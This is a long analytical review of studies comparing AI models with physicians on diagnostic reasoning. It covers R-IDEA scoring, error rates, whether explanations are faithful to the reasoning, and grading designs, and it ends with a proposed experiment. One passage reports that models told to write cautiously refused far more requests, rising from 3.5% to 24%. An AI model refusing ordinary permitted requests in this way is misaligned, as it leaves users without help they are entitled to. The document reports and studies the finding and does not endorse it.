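Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues first compared GPT-4 with physicians on the 20 NEJM Healer cases in a 2024 study. They gave the answers R-IDEA scores and counted how many contained incorrect reasoning. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the percentages, and *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning* gives the underlying counts.

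| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score (middle half of scores) | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 8 (4–9) |
| Estimated chance of scoring 8 or more | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Answers with incorrect reasoning | 11 of 80 (13.8%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 2 of 72 (2.8%) |

GPT-4 had the highest R-IDEA scores but also the largest share of answers with errors, and the group with the lowest scores had the smallest share. According to Healio's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with the senior author, Adam Rodman, diagnostic accuracy was similar in all three groups.

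Most of GPT-4's answers with errors must have received high scores. If 99% of its 80 answers scored 8 or more, only about one scored lower, so at least ten of the 11 answers with errors scored 8 or more. It is unclear whether any of the 11 got a perfect 10, since they could all be among the 33 answers that scored below 10.

R-IDEA allows this because it counts the findings a writer attaches to a diagnosis, whether or not they support it. For a patient with worsening heart failure, GPT-4 listed as an alternative chronic venous insufficiency, in which the leg veins fail to return blood properly, and cited the patient's swollen legs and bulging neck veins. The swelling fits, but diseased leg veins don't generally make the neck veins bulge. On a literal reading of the scale, the faulty sentence still earns both points for explaining an alternative.

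In a case of acid reflux, GPT-4 rated acute coronary syndrome slightly less likely because the patient wasn't breathless on exertion, when lying flat or at night. Those symptoms are more typical of heart failure, so their absence is only weak evidence against acute coronary syndrome. A careful grader could deny credit for such sentences, but the scale doesn't require it. Schaye and colleagues suggest that graders without clinical knowledge of the case may find every other domain easier to score than the summary.

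A useful answer can also lose points for its form. In one case, a 21-year-old wrestler had had knee pain for six weeks. GPT-4 named and justified six conditions, such as a torn meniscus and bursitis, but no infections. A physician wrote that there was too little information and that the cause could be musculoskeletal or an infection, such as a sexually transmitted one or Lyme disease. Later findings, including a rash and a camping trip in New Hampshire, pointed to Lyme arthritis. The physician's answer was mostly unranked categories, so it would probably earn one of the two points for the differential. GPT-4's first list was reasonable for knee pain that got worse with bending and standing, and by the last stage it had ranked Lyme arthritis first. But its first list would have earned the extra point because of its format.

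### How bad were the errors?

Rodman told Healio that GPT-4's errors were "all minor examples", some so small that listing them might look like nitpicking. That is fair for an answer that treated a trip to Texas as a possible source of a stomach infection, but less so for one that said an ectopic pregnancy should not be entirely dismissed in a 71-year-old woman. Neither error concerned the leading diagnosis, but a physician who acted on the second would order a pointless test.

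GPT-4 may also have made more errors because it made more claims. If every claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims has a 3% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 15 claims has a 14% chance. Those figures are close to the actual rates for the residents and GPT-4, even though each claim in the example is equally reliable. The attendings also had more answers with errors than the residents despite being more experienced, which is easier to explain if they wrote more. The published rates count answers with errors rather than wrong claims, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

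Mitchell reports that GPT-4 was wrong significantly more often than the residents. Its number of wrong answers differed from the attendings' by only one. GPT-4's higher scores therefore didn't come with fewer errors, but the data don't show that it reasoned worse than experienced physicians.

The main text of the article by Brodeur and colleagues reports o1-preview's R-IDEA scores on the same 20 cases but no count of incorrect reasoning. The answers that earned o1-preview its 78 perfect scores may have contained fewer errors than GPT-4's answers, or just as many.

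### Diagnosis without the prose

The best evidence that the models have real skill comes from tests where good writing could hardly help. One is the emergency-department experiment, with its bare lists of diagnoses. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients, out of 76, for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | First attending | Second attending |
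|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (triage) | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Some of the differences at the first two stages were statistically significant. By the time of hospital admission, o1's lead over the better attending had shrunk to two patients. Both attendings were internists, so the results don't show how o1 would compare with emergency physicians.

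In the published case conferences, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of the 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. On 101 of the conferences, it also did better than physicians from an earlier study at ranking the right diagnosis first and at including it among ten. In the experiment on probability estimates, which used no graders, o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4 overall, and clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

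Diagnostic accuracy and R-IDEA scores both rose from GPT-4 to o1-preview, which makes it unlikely that o1-preview's high scores reflect style alone. But a scale that measured only prose could also have produced this pattern if the newer model had improved at both writing and diagnosis.

Microsoft has since reported a larger lead over physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study that *Science* published in October. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order next. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches.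 On emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

These scores depend on the final diagnosis, so an eloquent justification does not raise them. The study also estimated the cost of each system's tests, and 박 reports that MAI-DxO's cost between a third and a half as much as those of existing systems. The lower cost makes indiscriminate listing, allenlimd's objection to the Grey Matters scores, a less plausible explanation for the result.

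The comparison favors the AI in one respect, because the physicians were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would do better.

A small study in Turkey links R-IDEA more directly to medical knowledge. Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, gave ten cases to ten junior residents, an ordinary GPT-4 and a GPT-4 supplied with clinical guidelines and algorithms. Two blinded rheumatologists scored the answers. The median R-IDEA scores were 7.0 for the residents, 7.5 for the ordinary GPT-4 and 8.5 for the GPT-4 with guidelines. Only the last score was significantly higher than the residents'.

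The guidelines also raised GPT-4's median score for choosing the initial treatment from 4.1 to 4.8 out of 5. This would be expected if R-IDEA scores reflect knowledge, although guidelines also provide the vocabulary and structure of a good note. Without the guidelines, GPT-4 scored 7.5 on R-IDEA, well below the median of 10 in Cabral and colleagues' study, so R-IDEA scores depend heavily on the cases and the graders.

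### Right answers with flawed arguments

A right diagnosis is only modest evidence that the explanation for it is sound, because a model can also recognise a disease or guess. Suppose that 60% of a model's explanations are sound, and that the diagnosis is right in 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 explanations, 78 would have a right diagnosis, and of those 54 would be sound and 24 unsound. Learning that the diagnosis was right would therefore raise the chance of a sound explanation only from 60% to 69%.

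In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar share in practice. They gave GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each one, it had to describe the image, recall the relevant medicine and reason to an answer. Nine physicians, one for each specialty, answered the same questions and then checked GPT-4V's three sections against the official explanations.

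GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians, who answered without looking anything up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of them, the reasoning in 12.4% and the recalled medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not identify two lesions photographed at different angles as the same disease.

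Most of the flaws concerned images, which NEJM Healer and most other written cases don't require a model to interpret, so the 12.4% for reasoning is the more relevant figure for those cases. GPT-4V also chose from five options, which makes it easier to reach the right answer despite such flaws than when a model has to name the disease itself. The problem also occurs with written questions. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025) describes one that a model answered correctly after flawed reasoning, and another that it got wrong after partly correct reasoning.

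The physicians who answered more of their own specialty's questions correctly also found flaws in a larger share of GPT-4V's answers (rank correlation 0.917 across the nine specialties). There was only one physician per specialty, so differences between the specialties' questions could partly explain this. But Jin and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who can solve a problem are better at spotting a bad solution to it. If so, a panel may rate an explanation highly because it is sound, or because the case was too hard for the graders to see what was wrong.

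Weak reasoning is even harder to detect in a differential, the list of likely diagnoses. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) points out that a disease can appear on the list even when the facts of the case barely support it. The emergency results are therefore good evidence that o1 could identify which diseases to consider, but not that its reasons were sound.

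### Where the lead is uncertain

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". Two of the results don't clearly support this.

One measure is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions that could quickly kill or disable a patient, that a differential includes. At the first stage of the NEJM Healer cases, o1-preview's differentials included a median of 92% of them. In the earlier study, the medians were 67% for both GPT-4 and residents and 50% for attendings. The differences from o1-preview were not significant, but the comparison used only 16 to 18 answers per group, against 72 to 80 for R-IDEA, so the result is compatible with a substantial advantage for o1-preview or with none. Although o1-preview had a large lead in perfect R-IDEA scores, these results do not firmly establish a similar lead on cannot-miss diagnoses,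 the measure closest to patient safety.

The other is the Landmark experiment, where o1-preview's estimated lead of 20.2 percentage points over physicians with conventional resources narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Missing significance here is weak evidence against the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that GPT-4 alone had already beaten the same physicians on the same cases by 16 points, a smaller lead that was significant (p = 0.03). GPT-4 had answered each case three times and o1-preview only once, which probably explains much of the difference in significance. The small sample is a bigger problem for the comparison between the two models, where o1-preview's estimated lead was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19.0 to 27.7.

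### When the familiar answer is missing

A model might also do well because a case resembles many others in its training data. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 68 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. If the right answer had been "Reassurance", for example, a model that reasoned its way to reassurance should now choose "None of the other answers".

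All six models gave fewer right answers. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three each lost between 18 and 25. All six had written out their reasoning before answering, but this did not prevent the losses.

Bedi and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions. Exam questions often ask for the best available option, and a test-taker may reasonably pick the second-best treatment when the best one is missing. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every other option outright, which is harder than recognising a good one. Physicians might also have lost marks, but the study didn't test any. The large differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two trained to reason at length before answering, lost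 the least.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did include physicians in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain, so a bleed there is impossible. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. On a question about measuring blood pressure in a patient with an amputated limb, o1 recommended forehead cuffs, which don't exist.

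The o1 model also outperformed two attending physicians on real emergency patients. This is compatible with its 48% score on the questions from Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, which were designed to trap models. That score shows that o1 could miss things that are obvious to a physician, but it doesn't measure how often o1 would do so with ordinary patients. The physicians who answered the questions also had blind spots. They averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%.

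These models all date from early 2025 or before, and the weakness may have shrunk since. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy, with no detectable difference between published questions and new ones written by experts, so memorised questions can't explain the result. But models from different developers gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which suggests that they had learned some of the same misleading associations.

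Written cases also don't test whether a model can tell which of a patient's statements are reliable. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026), six models diagnosed 1,273 cases by talking to simulated patients. Conversation by itself changed a model's accuracy by no more than six percentage points, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. An explanation can follow logically from what a patient said and still support the wrong diagnosis.

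### The right diagnosis, named and rejected

In CLExEval, where graders scored answers to cases with progressively fewer clues, models' reasoning seems to conflict directly with their answers. The reasoning mentioned the right disease in 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong diagnoses (68.6%) and in 44 of HuatuoGPT-o1's 100. Ajmal M. and colleagues call this a "reasoning-to-output mismatch" and conclude that GPT-4o-mini often knew the right diagnosis but failed to give it as its answer.

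The label is misleading because the prompt told both models to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones, and software then searched the reasoning for the name of the right disease. A response whose reasoning listed the disease, ruled it out and chose another would count as a mismatch, although the answer followed from the reasoning. The polished chest-pain explanation would also count as a mismatch, since it mentions aortic dissection before dismissing it. In GPT-4o-mini's two failures on the full reports, the report had named the disease.

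In a real mismatch, the reasoning would favour one diagnosis and the answer would give another, as in the exam question where DeepSeek R1 settled on the right option and then gave a different letter. Someone would have to read the 59 pieces of reasoning to count the real mismatches.

The 68.6% figure is more useful for showing where GPT-4o-mini went wrong. In most of its failures, its reasoning included the right disease but gave it too little weight. R-IDEA would rarely catch this mistake because it gives the same points whether two diagnoses are ranked in the right or wrong order. The 19-point rubric used for the Landmark cases is more likely to catch it.

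### Was that the real reason?

Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish a model's "reasoning outcome", its conclusion, from its "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads to that conclusion. They argue that most research on medical models has measured only the outcome. A written explanation is faithful only if it accurately describes the model's reasoning behaviour, and even a sound explanation may not do so.

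Suppose two models write the terse chest-pain explanation word for word. Both diagnose aortic dissection from the sudden pain that goes through to the back and the difference in blood pressure between the arms. Researchers then change those findings and ask each model how likely a dissection is.

| Version of the case | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Arm pressures now equal | 70% | 90% |
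| Arm pressures equal, pain gradual and only in the chest | 15% | 88% |

Models A and B give identical, sound explanations for a diagnosis. Model A's diagnosis depends on the findings it cites, but Model B's hardly does, perhaps because the case appeared in its training data. Even an expert physician could not tell from the explanations which model was which, because the models differ in how they respond to cases the physician hasn't seen.

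The table also shows why a single change isn't enough. If the researchers had only equalised the arm pressures and recorded each model's leading diagnosis, the diagnosis would still have been dissection for both. They might have concluded that Model A didn't use the arm pressures, when the other findings were strong enough to support the diagnosis without them.

*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as working through a differential diagnosis or updating probabilities. GPT-3.5 became less accurate with some of these prompts, but GPT-4 did about equally well with all of them. One explanation is that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis in its own way and then wrote it up in the requested style. The study offers two others. GPT-4 may reason so differently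 from physicians that their strategies don't help it, or it may already have been as accurate as the information in the cases allowed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bedi and colleagues' results raise a similar doubt. If a model chooses "Reassurance" when it is listed but fails to choose "None of the other answers" when "Reassurance" is missing, seeing the familiar option probably contributed to the original answer. An explanation that cited only the patient's symptoms would have omitted that influence. In CLExEval, GPT-4o-mini sometimes got a diagnosis right with less information but wrong with more, which is also hard to reconcile with weighing the clues in an orderly way. Both findings concern patterns across many questions, so neither shows that any particular explanation was unfaithful.

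Physicians' explanations can be unfaithful too. An experienced physician may recognise a dissection almost at once and put together the reasons afterwards. For that patient, this matters little if the reasons are sound, because a colleague can check them against the case. Faithfulness matters more for predicting what the same physician or model will do in the next case. Model B would be a dangerous adviser for a patient with a similar story but a different disease, however well it explained the original case.

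Graders may not see the step-by-step reasoning of newer models. GPT-5.1, which Ajmal M. and colleagues dropped from CLExEval, offered "a concise, clinically relevant explanation" instead. Physicians who graded that explanation would be judging a text written for readers, not the reasoning that came before it.

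## How can a study separate the quality of the prose from the quality of the reasoning?

A study can hold the prose constant and vary the reasoning, or do the reverse. Studies of medical AI have mostly tried the first, usually by giving human and AI answers the same format. This makes the comparison fairer, but measuring how much the prose affects ratings requires varying the prose while the reasoning stays the same.

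### Rewriting answers into one format

In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven AI models with five early-career cardiologists on 12 simulated emergencies during a heart procedure. A cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the models' answers and reformatted them to match the physicians' style. The researchers then told the 30 graders that all the answers came from trainees, which also removed any effect of labeling answers as AI or human. GPT-4o averaged 87.4 points out of 120, and the physicians averaged 80.7.

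Formatting probably doesn't explain that lead, but other differences in style might. The cardiologist edited only the models' answers, and Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the answers' tone or emphasis. The prompt also asked the models to reason step by step, an instruction the physicians didn't get.

Editing both the physicians' and the AI's texts doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited physicians' and an AI's summaries of hospital stays to meet one quality standard. The AI's summaries needed over 20% fewer edits, so the residents contributed more to the physicians' versions. Attending physicians then rated the two sets equal in overall quality, even though they rated the AI's about one point worse for false statements on a 10-point scale.

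*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan et al., 2026) matched AI and human answers for layout, length and language style. Five physicians each submitted five treatment dilemmas and rated three AI answers and one human answer to each. They rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but none of these differences would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the eight qualities tested (the smallest p-value was 0.010). The physicians never saw the answers in their original style, so the study can't show whether the matching removed an advantage for the AI. To find out, graders would have to score both the original and the rewritten answers.

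Rewriting takes clinicians' time, but there are quicker alternatives. CaBot's developers prompted their system to imitate experts' style. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, asked models to write about as much as the human authors and deleted phrases such as "As an AI chatbot". *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* suggested that its clinicians write 150 to 250 words but set no word limit for the AI. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) left the answers unchanged and analysed the results separately according to which answer was longer. This takes almost no extra work, but the two groups contain different questions, which may also differ in difficulty.

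### When an AI does the rewriting

An AI could rewrite hundreds of explanations in minutes, but it may change the reasoning along with the prose. Suppose a physician writes, "34-point gap between arm pressures. Heart attack less likely." An AI might turn this into "Because the arm pressures differ by 34 points, a heart attack is less likely." The physician may have meant that, but the AI supplied the inference, and a grader could give the physician credit for it. An AI might also correct a mistake, drop a detail that looks irrelevant, replace "possible" with "likely", or reorder the diagnoses so that they imply a ranking.

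Hosking and colleagues found that instructions about tone can change content. When they told models to write cautiously, the share of responses that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Models can also change only the style when told to change the content. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) gives examples in which an AI was told to insert medical errors into radiology reports but only made stylistic edits, such as replacing "In comparison with" with "Compared with", and another in which it changed nothing.

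Researchers can check a rewrite in three steps:

1. One clinician lists every claim in the original: each finding, the diagnosis it supports or opposes, how certain the writer is, the ranking and the plan.
2. A second clinician, who has not seen the original, makes the same list from the rewrite.
3. A third compares the lists and rejects any rewrite that adds, loses or strengthens a claim.

The check should include explanations with known errors, because an AI that corrects mistakes without flagging them would help the weakest reasoners most. Checking only a sample gives limited assurance. In the o1-preview study, a check of the cleaned-up emergency lists found one altered text in 100, which is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. A study with a few dozen explanations should check them all.

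It is safer to write both the plain and the polished version from an agreed list of claims, so that neither has the advantage of being the original.

### Planting known errors

In a planted-error test, researchers change one step of a sound explanation and count how many graders notice. Because the researchers wrote the errors, they don't need a panel to decide which texts are flawed. Most of the effort goes into writing errors that are realistic and clearly wrong.

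In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) planted single errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, in about half of a large set of clinical notes. Two doctors read 569 of the notes and judged correctly whether there was an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 65.9% and 66.8% when they also had to identify the sentence containing the error. The first doctor was therefore right that a note contained an error but pointed to the wrong sentence in about 14% of notes. Those answers would have counted as correct if the doctors had been scored only on whether they detected an error.

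A study should also count false alarms, because a grader who calls every text flawed will catch every error. If half the texts are flawed, that grader will also be right half the time. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) recommends scoring the correct and corrupted versions of a text as a pair. The grader gets a pair right only by flagging the corrupted version and accepting the correct one, so a grader who flags everything would score zero.

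Catch rates also depend on the task. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study of 200 radiology reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior readers caught 80.0%. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation of ordinary work in which physicians did much worse. Twenty primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Most of the physicians missed critical mistakes, according to Medical Economics. They were trying to answer messages, while the radiologists were looking for errors, and someone grading an explanation is probably doing something in between.

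A study of diagnostic explanations should plant errors in the reasoning, not just in the conclusion. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an AI to add three or four logical errors to an explanation of a skin disease. The AI must keep the patient's details and the correct diagnosis, and stay within 10% of the original length. A clinician would still need to confirm that the AI added those errors and no others.

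The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether physicians follow wrong AI advice. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their reasoning scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's. The researchers did not vary the fluency of the advice, so the trial shows that wrong advice does harm but not whether good prose makes the harm worse. NEJM Clinician nevertheless introduces it as a test of a "fluency trap". In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the AI's accuracy raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points when half the cases contained errors.

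*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) came closer to the necessary design by varying both errors and style, but it used general questions and no clinicians. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of its answer to each of 40 questions, varying the length, factual errors and quality of English. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand because GPT-4 sometimes left out the intended errors. Judges then chose between pairs of answers. The published ratings imply that crowdworkers would prefer a 100-word answer with several major factual errors to a correct 50-word answer about 58% of the time. The 20 expert judges, who had at least a master's degree, would choose the correct answer about 69% of the time. But the experts rated a long answer with about three minor errors almost the same as a short correct one. Their ratings are less precise because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

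### Scoring each step of the argument

Graders can also judge the reasoning separately from the writing by checking, at each step, whether the finding is true of this patient, whether it counts for or against the diagnosis as the writer claims, and whether the conclusion follows. Under *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, a right answer with invalid or incomplete reasoning should score poorly on the relevant items. This method shows where an argument fails, which a total score can't do. But it is slow. Physicians in the CQA-Eval study took almost twice as long to score single sentences as to score whole answers.

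Asking raters to score prose and reasoning separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge them independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being paired with the wrong question doesn't make an answer less accurate. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and GPT-4 rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers' ratings. Physicians may be better at separating these qualities, but neither study tested physicians.

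Some steps are also hard to score consistently. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), annotators agreed at least 75% of the time on whether reasoning contained factual errors, but no more than 33% of the time on how well it explained the final diagnosis. The second item had five possible ratings, which makes exact agreement harder.

One remedy is to have different people score clarity and soundness. Scoring the clarity of an explanation then can't influence a grader's soundness score, although the writing itself still could.

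### Taking points away

Penalties for needless steps address the listing problem. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, usefully defines a step as needless if it does not change the decision and a more direct, safer or cheaper alternative exists. Its example is an abdominal MRI for a patient with clear-cut appendicitis.

Suppose a model lists 30 tests for weight loss, of which 15 are on the rubric and 15 are needless, while a physician names six tests that are all on the rubric. Which of them scores higher can depend on the size of the penalty for needless tests.

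| Penalty per needless test | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 |
| 0.5 points | 7.5 | 6 |
| 1 point | 0 | 6 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of 0.6 points. Whoever writes the rubric should therefore set the penalties by harm and cost before seeing any answers. An answer should lose more points for a needless bone marrow biopsy than for a needless blood count. Even then, clinicians will disagree about which tests are needless.

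In one analysis, Bologna and colleagues counted a whole answer as incorrect if even one sentence was incorrect. This rule puts long answers at a disadvantage because they have more sentences that could be wrong.

Penalties discourage listing everything, but they do not correct for polish. A plain and a polished explanation with the same claims would lose the same points, and the polished one could still make a better impression.

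### Comparing only correct answers

If two explanations reach the same correct diagnosis, graders can't prefer one just because its answer is right. But the explanations can still differ in accuracy. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a case in which their model correctly diagnosed an eye disease but described mild inflammation in the eye's front chamber, where the examination had found none.

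MedGuideX is a small model that Shen and colleagues trained on clinical guidelines. In May 2026, they reported a comparison with GPT-5.0 on 30 published cases that both models had solved. Two practising physicians each judged 20 cases, ten of them in common, which gave 40 judgements of each quality. For each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and the two models' explanations, unlabelled and in random order.

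| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5.0 better | Same | MedGuideX's share, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 | 79% |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 | 92% |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 | 52% |

The physicians rated the two models about equally for clarity but clearly preferred MedGuideX's reasoning. This is some evidence that physicians can judge an explanation's substance separately from its presentation. If a halo effect from clear writing had driven all the ratings, the four rows should have looked more alike.

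This evidence is limited. The instructions defined clarity mainly as being concise and focused, which is different from polish. With only 33 clear preferences, the 95% confidence interval for MedGuideX's share on clarity runs from about 35% to 67%, even assuming the judgements were independent. The 85% for evidence leaves out 20 ties, so physicians preferred MedGuideX in 17 of all 40 judgements.

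Shen and colleagues didn't match the explanations for length, so length could account for much of MedGuideX's lead in completeness. In the eye case, MedGuideX's reasoning ran to about 230 words and GPT-5.0's to 55, though this case was not one of the 30 because GPT-5.0 got it wrong. Both physicians were given the same ten cases so that their agreement could be measured, but the paper gives no figure for it. The sample page from the questionnaire also shows one response with the wrong diagnosis, acute pancreatitis. If physicians judged that page as printed, at least one case broke the study's rule against including wrong diagnoses.

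Choosing only solved cases leaves out every explanation that argues well for a wrong diagnosis. It can also give a misleading picture of the models. The physicians preferred MedGuideX's explanations, but on the full set of 897 cases MedGuideX was right only 41.4% of the time, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5.0.

### A complete design

Planted errors, controlled rewriting and correct diagnoses can all go into one experiment. Each case would have four explanations, which are sound or flawed and plain or polished. For the man with the aortic dissection, they could look like this:

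| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | It's aortic dissection because the pain was sudden and went through to the back and the arm pressures are 34 points apart. A normal troponin at two hours doesn't exclude a heart attack. He needs a CT angiogram now. | The diagnosis is aortic dissection, given the sudden onset of pain radiating to the back and a 34-point difference between the arm pressures. A normal troponin at two hours does not exclude myocardial infarction. He requires an immediate CT angiogram. |
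| **Flawed** | The same, but "A normal troponin at two hours excludes a heart attack." | The same, but "A normal troponin at two hours excludes myocardial infarction." |

All four versions give the right diagnosis in 38 to 40 words, so neither the answer nor the length reveals the flaw. Each grader reads only one version of each case, because anyone who saw two would notice what had changed. Across all the cases, each grader reads the four versions equally often, and each version of a case has the same number of graders.

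Graders score from 0 to 10 how well the findings support the conclusions. R-IDEA would not work here because it would give the sound and flawed versions the same score. The graders mark any errors only after they have scored everything, since looking for errors could change how they read.

Suppose the average scores are:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
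| Flawed | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.8 |

The researchers would fit this regression, where *polished* and *flawed* are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't:

*score = b₀ + b₁ × polished + b₂ × flawed + b₃ × polished × flawed + case + grader + error*

- **b₀ = 7.0** is the average score of a sound, plain explanation.
- **b₁ = 0.2** is what polish adds to a sound explanation.
- **b₂ = −2.0** is what the flaw costs in plain prose.
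- **b₃ = 0.6** is the extra benefit of polish when the reasoning is flawed. The flaw costs only 1.4 points in polished prose, so polish hides 0.6 points of the penalty.

*Case* and *grader* are random effects. The model therefore allows for some cases getting higher scores and some graders being more generous, and it treats the cases and graders as samples from larger populations. The average style effect is b₁ + b₃/2, or half a point.

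How many graders would it take to detect that half-point? Assume that random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Some graders will also care more about polish than others, and polish will help some cases more than others, so assume that the style effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across graders and 0.5 across cases. (The regression then needs a separate style effect for each grader and case.) The variance of the estimated average style effect is:

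*4 × 1.5² / number of scores + 0.5² / graders + 0.5² / cases*

The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs a standard error of about 0.18.

| Graders | Cases | Scores | Standard error | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 0.25 | 52% |
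| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.27 | 45% |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.17 | 82% |

Twenty graders, each scoring 40 cases, would be enough to detect the effect. A study with the same total of 800 scores from only four graders would detect it less than half the time, because the graders' personal tastes would not average out. Even with unlimited cases, a study with four graders would have only about a 52% chance of detecting it. Most of the studies of written explanations described so far used two to five graders.

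These estimates depend on assumptions that a pilot study could replace with measurements. If random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of detection with 20 graders and 40 cases would fall from 82% to 72%. The same design has about an 80% chance of detecting the 0.6-point interaction, but only if the interaction is equally large for every grader and case.

Differences in graders' leniency don't appear in the formula because every grader reads both plain and polished texts. Cicek and colleagues' confidence interval for GPT-4o implies that graders' average scores for the same answers had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. If ten graders had read only plain texts and ten others only polished ones, differences in leniency alone would have given the difference between the groups' average scores a standard error of 0.49 points, almost as large as the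 effect.

The experiment would be fairly cheap to run. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study spent 239 seconds on a whole answer and earned $25 an hour. At that rate, each grader would need about 2.7 hours for 40 explanations, and all 20 graders would need 53 hours, which would cost about $1,300. Reading the cases and marking the errors would add to that, and writing and checking 160 explanations would probably take more work than grading them.
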